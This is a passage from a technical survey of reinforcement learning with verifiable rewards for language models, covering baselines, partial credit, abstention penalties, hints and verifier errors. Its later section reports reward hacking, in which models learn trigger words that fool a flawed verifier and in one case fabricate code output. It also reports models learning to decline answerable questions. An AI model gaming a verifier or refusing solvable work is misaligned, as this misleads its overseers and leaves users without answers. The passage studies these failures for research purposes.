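For a policy with a separate score for each response, setting the baseline V below the old policy's average reward provably gives a policy that is at least as good as the old one and still produces a wide range of responses. Once V reaches that average, the policy typically collapses onto one response. In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on MATH with rewards of 1 and −1, and the copy that generated responses was replaced every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the group mean as the baseline collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable. In a group of eight with one success, this raises the correct response's advantage from 1.75 to 1.85 and weakens each penalty from −0.25 to −0.15.

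On very hard prompts, the same shift rewards wrong responses. In an all-wrong group, every response gets an advantage of +0.1, and in a group of 64 with one success, each wrong response gets about +0.07. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets the shift as extra supervised training on the old policy's responses, which keeps the new policy close to them. When nearly all of those responses are wrong, this extra training mostly reinforces mistakes.

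A later comparison is consistent with this concern. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that Arnal and colleagues' method averaged 48.4% on seven maths benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. But it scored lower than GRPO on AMC 2023 and both AIME sets, including 14.2% against 18.5% on AIME 2025. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of these differences.

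### When a failure beats the group average

Partial credit is an obvious way to distinguish a near-miss from a hopeless attempt. Suppose a verifier grades eight programs by the share of tests they pass, and a program is correct only if it passes them all. The average reward in this group is 0.25:

| Tests passed | Programs | Reward minus group mean | Reward minus a baseline of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
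| 100% | 1 | +0.75 | +0.10 |
| 60% | 1 | +0.35 | −0.30 |
| 20% | 2 | −0.05 | −0.70 |
| 0% | 4 | −0.25 | −0.90 |

The program that passes 60% of the tests scores above the group average, so GRPO reinforces it almost half as strongly as the correct program. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs. If the group contained no correct program, the 60% program would get the largest positive advantage.

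Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, found this in practice, where 18% of the responses in an early batch of 512 were failures with a positive advantage. Their method, CoRPO, uses the group mean or the lowest acceptable reward as its baseline, whichever is larger. Setting that minimum at 0.9 gives the last column of the table, where every failure gets a negative advantage, closer to 0 for near-misses. Once the group mean rises above the minimum, CoRPO uses the mean, which favors the best acceptable responses over the merely adequate ones. The minimum needs to be set carefully, because at 1 the correct program's advantage here would be 0 and the model would learn only from failures.

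CoRPO was tested by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge which of two programs was correct. The model learned this task more slowly with CoRPO than with GRPO, but it generalised better to other kinds of problem. The test sets were small, with 98 to 196 examples each.

CoRPO's correction is weaker than the signs of the advantages suggest. While the baseline is constant, subtracting it does not change the average update. If the policy has a separate score for each response, a response gains probability on average whenever its reward exceeds the policy's average reward, and the 60% program's reward of 0.6 still does. CoRPO prevents any one group from directly pushing up that program, but it penalizes worse programs more heavily, which raises the 60% program's probability over many groups. To stop training from favouring the program at all, the designer has to give it less credit.

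### All-or-nothing and graded rewards

Graded rewards can also do worse than all-or-nothing ones. In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about databases by first selecting the relevant columns and then writing a query using only those columns. They compared two rewards for column selection. The all-or-nothing reward required an exact match with the set of columns that had most often led to correct queries. The graded reward gave credit for covering part of any successful set, minus a penalty for columns that no successful query had used.

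On the 1,534 questions of the BIRD benchmark, the model answered 63.6% correctly before reinforcement learning. The all-or-nothing reward raised this to 65.3%, while the graded reward lowered it to 62.1%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the graded reward encouraged column selections that looked reasonable but were incomplete. Through much of training, it also produced gradients about twice as large for column selection as for query writing, and both steps shared one network.

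Another flaw in the graded reward was that a model could earn full marks by selecting every column that any successful query had used, even if one query needed only a few of them. The two rewards therefore had different optima, so the comparison is weak evidence about partial credit in general. The reward for the query itself was all-or-nothing in both runs. Successes weren't rare either, since the researchers had kept only questions for which between 2 and 14 of 16 sampled queries were correct.

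Grading is safer when it distinguishes among correct responses, as the reward for speed did in the C++ experiment with Tail-Likelihood RL. Similarly, Chen and colleagues subtract up to 0.5 from the reward for long correct outputs, so a correct output always earns at least 0.5 and an incorrect one always earns 0. Reinforcement learning cut the average output from 1,900 to 930 tokens, and accuracy still rose.

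### Bonuses that outrank correctness

A bonus that incorrect responses can also earn is riskier. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, wanted a model's consistency across repeated attempts to indicate whether it was right. They added a bonus for correct responses that agree with the rest of the group and for incorrect responses that don't. If a is the share of the other responses that give the same answer and λ is the weight of the bonus, the total rewards are

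- correct: 1 + λa
- incorrect: λ(1 − a)

Suppose one of eight responses is correct and the seven wrong answers all differ, so a is 0 for every response. The correct response earns 1 and each wrong one earns λ. Yu and colleagues raised λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At 1.2, the correct response earns the lowest reward, and GRPO's standardisation magnifies the 0.2 difference into an advantage of −2.65 for the correct response and +0.38 for each wrong one.

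A correct response never earns less than 1 and an incorrect one never earns more than λ, so keeping **λ below 1** prevents this in every group. With several bonuses, the most that they can add up to must be less than the reward gap Δ. If K of N responses are correct and agree, while the wrong ones all differ, the correct ones rank higher when

1 + λ(K−1)/(N−1) > λ, or λ < (N−1)/(N−K).

For groups of eight, the limit is 1 with one correct response, 1.17 with two and 1.4 with three. A weight of 1.2 can therefore reverse the ranking only when one or two responses are correct, which is usual on hard prompts that the model can sometimes solve.

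As intended, the bonus narrowed the gap between a Llama model's confidence and its accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the gap fell from 0.29 to 0.10, compared with 0.26 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 27.0%, but training on correctness alone raised it to 30.8%. Reversed rankings may have contributed to that shortfall, but Yu and colleagues did not test this. When they used the bonus without the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3%, because the model could earn the bonus by giving different wrong answers.

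Limiting the weight to 1 might do little harm to calibration. On a Qwen model, most of the improvement in calibration came in the first 4,000 of 10,000 training examples, when the rising weight was presumably still below 1.

### When declining pays

In some uses, a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p − c(1−p) on average, so attempting beats declining only if

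**p > c/(1+c).**

The model should answer if its chance of being right is above 50% when c = 1, or above 75% when c = 3.

| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering, c = 1 | Average reward for answering, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.98 | −2.96 |
| 60% | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | +0.60 | +0.20 |

For a prompt with a 1% pass rate, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if c is below about 0.01. Declining may be right for a medical question, but it makes no sense for a theorem with a proof checker, where a failed attempt only uses up computing time.

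*TruthRL* (2025) uses the three-level reward with c = 1. Under a two-level reward, declining and answering wrongly both earn −1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. With three levels, declining became steadily more common in groups where the reward favoured it. It became less common in groups that contained both a refusal and a correct answer, so the model was not simply learning to decline everything. Even in a group with a correct answer, however, declining has a positive advantage at c = 1 if wrong answers outnumber correct ones, as they usually do on a hard prompt.

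### How a penalty can teach a model to stop trying

The threshold depends on the model's current pass rate, but training is supposed to raise that rate. A model might be right in 10% of its attempts at a prompt but able to learn to be right in 90%. If c = 3 and a group of 16 contains one correct answer, thirteen wrong ones and two refusals, the average reward is about −2.4. Before standardising, the correct answer gets an advantage of +3.4 and each refusal gets +2.4, so the two refusals together get a larger advantage than the correct answer.

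As the model declines more often, it finds fewer correct answers. If it attempts the prompt every time, a group of 16 responses contains a correct answer 81% of the time. If it declines 90% of the time, this falls to 15%. Once it always declines, every response earns 0 and the group provides no training signal, so the model never learns to solve a prompt it could sometimes have answered correctly.

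Under GRPO, making c very small does not solve this, because standardising cancels the size of c in a group of only refusals and wrong answers, just as it cancels the size of a small formatting bonus. With four refusals and twelve wrong answers, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 whether c is 3 or 0.001. At c = 0.001, the model should attempt any prompt it solves more than 0.1% of the time. But at a 1% pass rate, twelve attempts all fail 89% of the time, and each of those groups trains the model to decline. Without the division by the standard deviation, a refusal's advantage in these groups is proportional to c again. A designer could also start with c = 0 and raise it once pass rates have stopped improving.

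Models can also start declining questions when nobody intended it. One baseline that Yu and colleagues tested rewards a model only for how well its stated confidence matches its correctness. A Mistral model trained this way declined 34.5% of the questions in HotpotQA and 27.6% in NQ-Open, another question set. Its NQ-Open accuracy was 19.3%, compared with 41.9% for the untrained model, partly because refusals counted as wrong.

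In Yu and colleagues' own method, the model attempts every question during training. When someone later uses the model, a program samples several answers and withholds them if they disagree too much. Accuracy on the remaining questions, averaged over all possible cut-offs, was 55.5% for a Qwen model, compared with 50.7% after training on correctness alone. If the confidence scores are well calibrated, users can choose a cut-off based on how bad they consider a mistake. Someone who considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right one is good would accept only answers with more than 75% confidence.

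## What can be done when no sampled response is correct?

The reward for a correct response affects training only if some response earns it. When every response in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero, so raising the reward for success from 1 to 1,000 has no effect, and neither does MaxRL's extra weight on rare successes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. On these problems the advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

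Penalising failures, or grading them by how close they came to being correct, produces an update but gives the model no example of a correct response.

### How common these groups are

*EP-GRPO* (2026) analysed the logs of a GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight responses. Of 16,882 training steps, 59% produced groups with identical rewards, and the share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. These figures combine all-wrong and all-correct groups, and the rise probably comes from problems that the model had mastered. On harder data, more of the identical-reward groups are all wrong. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced no correct response in 32 attempts on more than half of the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, a common training set.

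*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems for which every sampled response was wrong and a model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that such problems hinder training, because a worse model fails more problems anyway.

A model may be able to solve a problem even when every response in a group is wrong. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) looked at 218 hard MATH prompts that had earned a small Qwen model no reward in at least one of five training runs. With 128 responses per prompt, a single checkpoint solved 116 of the prompts at least once. More sampling can help with prompts like these, but if the pass rate is one in a million, the designer has to change the prompt or the training data instead.

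### Skipping the prompt

The simplest remedy is to skip the prompt. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced *dynamic sampling*, which discards prompts whose sampled responses are all correct or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full. Adding it to the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the paper's five changes to GRPO. However, AIME has only 30 problems, and the team added dynamic sampling last, so its effect without the other four changes is unknown.

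Dynamic sampling helps by replacing the discarded groups, which had no reward gradient. Each update then averages over a larger number of informative groups, which reduces noise much as a larger batch would. The balance between easy and hard prompts among these groups stays the same. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 50% and half have 1%. With 16 responses per prompt, about 87% of the groups containing both correct and incorrect responses come from the easier half, with or without dynamic sampling.

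Dynamic sampling also requires generating more responses. At a 1% pass rate, the model must write about 108 responses for every group of 16 that contains both correct and incorrect ones. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids some of this sampling by predicting each prompt's difficulty first, but prompts that it predicts to be too hard then get no attempts. *DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner, but *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that accuracy improved more without it late in training. The latter paper suggests that the filter can remove correct responses and leave only worse ones, but this doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which discards whole groups.

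### Dropped groups and reward normalisation

GRPO already ignores all-wrong groups, since their advantages are zero. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, argue that this explains most of its lead over plain REINFORCE. They used groups of four and rewards of 1 and −1, and averaged accuracy over three maths benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
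|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Correct responses only, with clipping | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE without all-correct or all-wrong groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Removing the uniform groups was enough for REINFORCE to match GRPO. In separate runs on the Llama model, removing only the all-wrong groups gave most of the gain in training reward, while removing only the all-correct groups did little. Dividing by the standard deviation as well added almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO works well because it discards bad groups, not because it normalises rewards.

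The result depends on failures earning a reward of −1. Without a baseline, an all-wrong group then lowers the probability of all four responses. If failures had earned 0, those groups would have contributed nothing, and there would have been no harm to remove. GRPO avoids the harm by subtracting the group mean, which is one of the two steps in its normalisation. The experiment therefore bears mainly on the other step, dividing by the standard deviation.

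Even there, groups of four are a weak test of dividing by the standard deviation. A mixed group of four has one, two or three correct responses, so with rewards of 1 and −1 its standard deviation is 0.87 or 1, and dividing by it changes the relative weight of two groups by at most 15%. In groups of 64, the division can change the relative weight fourfold.

One of their runs also doesn't fit the explanation. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives every uniform group an advantage of zero, so it should have helped about as much as removing those groups. But it did not improve the reward, and the policy moved further from the starting model. How the mixed groups were weighted must also have mattered. The study is good evidence that penalising every response in an all-wrong group can do damage, and that dividing by the standard deviation matters little in small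 groups.

### Sampling hard prompts more

Let p be the probability that a response is correct, and let E be the average number of responses needed to find the first correct one. The first attempt uses one response. If it fails, which happens with probability 1−p, an average of E more responses are needed. So E = 1 + (1−p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

| Pass rate p | Average number to first success | Number for a 50% chance of success | Number for a 95% chance |
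|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

Giving every prompt this many attempts would waste most of the attempts. Suppose a batch has 90 prompts with a 50% pass rate and 10 with a 1% pass rate. Sampling 100 responses per prompt takes 10,000 responses in total, while stopping at each prompt's first correct response takes 1,180 on average.

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stopping rule of this kind. Its best version samples in rounds and stops sampling for a prompt once it has enough correct and enough incorrect responses, or after 32 responses. It then picks four responses for the update, half of them correct if possible. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this version averaged 47.6% on maths benchmarks, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with groups of four, 47.3% for GRPO with groups of 16 and 45.9% for DAPO. On three other models,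 the gain over GRPO was 1.1 to 1.3 points. Each training step took 2.8 times as long as GRPO's on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter one.

The extra samples may not explain all of the gain, because the method also multiplies each prompt's update by one over its estimated pass rate, as MaxRL does. The experiment also left out the hardest prompts, since Xiong and colleagues had removed every problem that the starting model failed 16 times in a row. Sampling up to 32 responses would produce a correct one only 28% of the time at a pass rate of 1%, and 3% of the time at 0.1%.

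### Giving part of the solution

A hint can make successes common without thousands of attempts. POPE, a method from Qu and colleagues, gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and asks it to continue. They chose 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening that led to at least one success, and used a short random opening if none did. They then trained on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted prompts. The table gives results without hints on the training problems and on HMMT, a university-run competition for school students.

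| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, half with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Supervised training on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| The same, with hints | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
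| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| The same, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

Hints raised pass@16 on the hard problems by almost ten points over ordinary training. The gain on HMMT suggests that the model did more than memorise the training problems. But ordinary training also helped considerably. The starting model's pass rate on these problems was about 0.6% in the new evaluation, so 128 failures in a row did not mean that the model could never solve them.

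### Why a hinted success is different

With a hint, the model may write a response that it would almost never write alone. If training keeps the hint in the prompt when it computes the update, as POPE does, the update raises the pass rate with the hint, but not necessarily the pass rate without it. *Teach to Learn* (2026) warns that such updates can favour solving with hints over solving without them.

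Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer in POPE to reasoning models' habit of going back over earlier steps. This means that a model working from a hint also practises on early parts of the problem that it can reach without the hint. They tested this by telling the model not to repeat or rephrase the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them.

The alternative is to remove the hint h from the prompt when computing the update, and to correct for how the response was sampled. The exact correction multiplies each response's contribution by

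π(y | x) / π_old(y | x, h),

where π_old is the policy that sampled the response. Suppose the model succeeds 50% of the time with the hint and 0.1% without. At the start of the update, this ratio averages 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 over the correct hinted responses. Successes become 500 times as frequent, but each counts for 500 times less. Under REINFORCE, the average update is therefore the same tiny one that unhinted sampling would give. The hint can make it less noisy but not larger.

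*Beacon* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, applies such a ratio to each token and clips it. If a token has a probability of 0.9 with the hint and 0.01 without it, its ratio is about 0.01, so the update barely reinforces the step the hint supplied.

*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs no reference solution. A small controller makes certain connecting words more likely at points where the model is uncertain, which pushes the reasoning in new directions. The update does not correct for the controller's influence and treats the responses as if the model had chosen those words unaided. The responses therefore keep their full weight, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the unaided pass rate. Guided-RLVR averaged 1.1 to 2.8 points more than the best competing method in four comparisons. Its controller had first been trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1,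 which the other methods did not use.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, try to choose hints that the model can later do without. They define a response's *hint reliance* as

log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x),

and average it over the correct hinted responses. Writing p_h for the pass rate with the hint, they prove that

**p ≥ p_h × exp(−average reliance).**

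The average reliance equals log(p_h/p) plus the KL divergence between the distributions of correct responses with and without the hint. The divergence can't be negative, so the average reliance is at least log(p_h/p), and rearranging gives the lower bound on p. If half the hinted attempts succeed and the average reliance is 2, the pass rate without the hint is at least 6.8%. If the average reliance is 6.2, the lower bound is only 0.1%.

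A second model reads the problem, a failed response and the reference solution, then writes four hints. It receives a higher reward for hints that produce mixed groups and have low reliance. For one geometry problem, it wrote an 18-word hint that suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and 13% of attempts succeeded. A version trained without the reliance term wrote a 108-word hint that set up the equations, and 38% succeeded.

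| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, six maths benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B, six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Learned hints, reliance ignored | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Learned hints, low reliance preferred | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Discouraging reliance helped on both models, although the bound explains little of the improvement. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide the reliance by the response's length. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing. The method also took 3.8 times as long per step as GRPO on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen, so GRPO might have come closer to its results with the same computing time.

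*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler filter, keeping a hinted response only if it earns a higher reward than every unhinted attempt at the same problem. This avoids hinted updates on problems the model can already solve, but it doesn't test whether a response depends on the hint.

### Training on the reference solution

If a full solution is available, the model can train on it directly, but this did badly in the POPE experiment. Supervised training on the human-written solutions reached a pass rate of 2.0% on the hard problems, compared with 13.6% for reinforcement learning without any solutions, and it lowered AIME 2025 accuracy from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in style between human solutions and the model's own reasoning. In Ma and colleagues' preference training, the model's own correct responses also worked better than reference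 solutions.

Solutions written by another model don't always fit the model being trained any better. LUFFY, which Xia and colleagues include in their comparison, replaces one response in each group with one from DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 41.7% on the Qwen model, slightly above GRPO, but 14.7% on the smaller Llama model, below the 17.8% that Llama scored before training. Qu and colleagues accept that hints may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. Some form of training on the solution may then be necessary.

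### Starting with easier problems

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a task with adjustable difficulty. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped network and must find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never succeeded, and reinforcement learning did not improve it.

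They then tried methods that score individual reasoning steps. VinePPO completes the response several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, then scores the step by the difference in success rate. If every completion fails, both rates are zero and the step gets no credit. Another method uses a stronger model to write the completions. This gave non-zero scores but still no successes. Training the model to maximize the best score among several attempts also failed.

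Mixing in an equal number of networks with five branches of five nodes solved the problem, with no change to the algorithm. A model trained only on these smaller networks solved about 65% of the large ones. The easier problems had to require a method that also works on the large networks. When the easier networks had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and give up. When their paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Neither mixture helped with the large networks, but a mixture of all the sizes did.

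In the POPE experiment, adding easy maths problems had the opposite effect. The pass rate on hard problems fell from 13.6% to 8.2% with 256 easy problems and to 2.2% with 1,000. Part of the drop may reflect less practice on hard problems, which made up only a fifth of the larger mixture. Qu and colleagues also attribute it to interference, in which updates that improve performance on easy problems slow progress on hard ones. When they trained on one hard problem and one easy one, the model learned the hard problem slightly faster if the easy one was closely related and considerably slower if it was unrelated. The same search method works on small and large networks, whereas two competition problems may have very little in common.

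Partial credit from a judge model could in principle supply a training signal without any easier problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, gave failed responses credit for the steps before their first error. On a training set of 1,758 problems that a small Qwen3 model mostly failed, this produced a MATH-500 score of 75.7%, compared with 75.3% using the answer key alone. That 0.4-point difference is smaller than the gap between two evaluations of the same unchanged model.

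Ordering problems by difficulty also requires measuring their difficulty. Chakma and colleagues labelled a prompt hard if its pass rate was at most 10%. When they measured pass rates twice independently, with 8 to 16 responses per prompt, only 63–73% of the prompts labelled hard in either measurement were labelled hard in both. They project that reaching 90% would take 242 responses per prompt. One version of Reinforce-Ada spreads the measurement over training by keeping a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate that gives older results less weight. The estimate starts from an assumed non-zero pass rate, so it never reaches zero and the prompt keeps getting attempts.

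## When does rewarding only the correct answer work, and when does it fail?

Hints, extra sampling and heavier weights are all ways to learn more from rare successes. They help only if a response that earns a reward of 1 is actually a success, which is hardest to guarantee on the prompts where successes are rarest.

### How many rewards are deserved

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct responses and 2% of incorrect ones. At a pass rate of 1%, 1,000 responses include 10 correct ones, of which it accepts 9.5 on average, and 990 incorrect ones, of which it accepts 19.8. Only 9.5 of the 29.3 rewards, or 32%, go to correct responses. On easier prompts the same verifier does well:

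| Pass rate | Share of rewards going to correct responses | False acceptance rate needed to make that share 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 84% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 32% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.011% |

False rejections matter less than false acceptances. At a 1% pass rate, if the verifier accepted only half of the correct responses, the share of rewards going to correct responses would fall from 32% to 20%. Halving the false acceptances instead would raise that share from 32% to 49%.

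Methods that favour hard prompts magnify these errors. With equal numbers of prompts at pass rates of 50% and 1%, and 16 responses per prompt, incorrect responses receive 9% of all positive advantage if training uses the reward minus the group mean, 13% under GRPO and 29% under MaxRL. On a prompt that the model can't solve, 28% of groups still contain an accepted response, and each of those updates reinforces an incorrect response. Sampling until the first acceptance doesn't help either. At a pass rate of 0.1%, that takes about 48 attempts, and the accepted response is wrong 95% of the time.

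The harm from verifier errors depends on the kind of verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. At the language model's error rates, if 1% of responses were correct, about one in 40 rewarded responses would be correct.

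Even rule-based checkers accept different answers depending on their settings. Gupta and Joshi's *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests them by rewriting the reference answer in an equivalent form, so any rejection is an error. Four configurations accepted between 54% and 95% of these rewrites. One also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

### Why learning can survive mostly undeserved rewards

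A verifier that gives two-thirds of its rewards to wrong responses sounds useless, but it need not be. If its errors are random, any particular incorrect response earns a reward 2% of the time, while a correct one earns it 95% of the time. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a model of GRPO in which only the sign of this difference decides whether the policy learns. They call it J:

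J = true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate.

For the verifier above, J is 0.93. In the simplest version of their model, the policy has a single score z that sets the pass rate p, as in the earlier comparison of REINFORCE, GRPO and MaxRL.

1. A correct response earns J more than an incorrect one on average. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the gap between the two advantages is J/σ.
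2. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for a correct response and −p for an incorrect one. Averaging over responses gives an update to z of p(1−p)J/σ.
3. A small change in z changes p by p(1−p) times as much, so p changes at a rate proportional to

**p²(1−p)² × J/σ.**

Every factor except J is positive, so the pass rate climbs towards 1 if J is above zero, falls towards 0 if J is below zero, and has no tendency to move if J is zero. Noise would then affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. With a KL penalty, the pass rate instead settles at an intermediate level that depends on J.

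The slowdown is worst on hard prompts, where false acceptances inflate σ. By this formula, learning with the example verifier proceeds at 93% of normal speed when the pass rate is 50%, at 55% when it is 1%, and at 21% when it is 0.1%.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems, with random errors in the verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

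| Correct responses accepted | Incorrect responses accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every case. The two runs at J = 0.3 also fit the formula. Learning should begin more than twice as fast with false rejections as with false acceptances, because σ is smaller at the starting pass rate. The runs lasted only two passes through the data, which is too short to confirm that noisy training would eventually catch up.

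Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training tolerates random errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on basic Python problems and scored it by the share of unit tests its programs passed. In some runs, they reversed all the test results for a random share of groups. Reversing 20% of groups lowered the score by less than a point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, although the error margins allow for larger drops.

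Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. This is a mild error because the average advantage keeps its sign and 40% of its size even when 30% of groups are reversed. Errors in individual responses did more damage. At a 10% rate, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it to 0.891. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model's predictions of the results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The claim in the paper's title therefore doesn't apply to every imperfect verifier.

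### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Now suppose that all of the example verifier's false acceptances come from one trick, such as an opening phrase. The model uses the trick in 2% of its incorrect responses, and the verifier accepts every one of them. Before training, the verifier still accepts 95% of correct responses and 2% of incorrect ones, so J is still 0.93. But the trick is twice as common as a correct response and slightly more likely to earn the reward, so training favours it. As the trick spreads, the false acceptance rate climbs towards 100% and J drops below zero.

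In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors of both kinds to an exact verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model for 500 steps, then measured true accuracy on new sums.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3, pass@1 | OLMo3, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
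| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the models added the word and mostly kept calculating correctly. Soon nearly every response passed, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. With "python", the models learned to write code they could not run and then made up its output.

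Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the model uses the trigger before training and the average advantage that an exact verifier would give to responses containing it. A common trigger ruins the policy if it goes with wrong answers, but only stalls the policy if it goes with right ones. A rare trigger that goes with wrong answers tends to disappear, because the accurate part of the reward discourages it.

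That last protection is probably weaker on hard prompts. Under GRPO with exact verdicts, an incorrect response has an advantage of −1 at a 50% pass rate but only −0.1 at 1%. At such low pass rates, the honest reward hardly discourages a trigger that comes with wrong answers.

Using the exact verifier on every tenth step largely fixed the stalled runs, but the "python" run needed it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger, but they also reasoned correctly.

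Persistent errors in the reward don't always give the model something to exploit. Weak unit tests accept the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared training runs that used the three or so tests that come with each problem in a common Python dataset with runs that used about a hundred additional tests per problem. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.2 points. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs in the audit were genuinely wrong.

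The share of such programs did not grow during training. In the largest category of errors, Zhang found 55 different wrong programs and no sign of a common trick, so the model could learn little from them that would earn reward on other problems. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. Exploitation might increase with larger models or longer training.

Wrong answer keys are worse than weak tests because they make the verifier reject the correct answer and accept a particular wrong one, so J is negative on those prompts. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on keys taken from the model's own mistakes. With all keys wrong, it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys. With 10% wrong, the average drop was 1.5 points. They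 also checked 600 human-written database queries from a standard training set and corrected 372. Training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

Selecting hard prompts raises the share that have wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of a dataset's keys are wrong and the model never solves 10% of the remaining problems. If its answers never match the wrong keys, about a third of the problems it appears never to solve have a wrong key.

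### Right answers from bad reasoning

Suppose a model works out a problem properly 1% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. If the verifier checks only the final answer, the answer's format determines how much a correct response reveals:

| Answer format | Chance that a guess is right | Pass rate | Correct responses with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 50.5% | 2% |
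| Four options | 25% | 25.8% | 4% |
| Ten options | 10% | 10.9% | 9% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |

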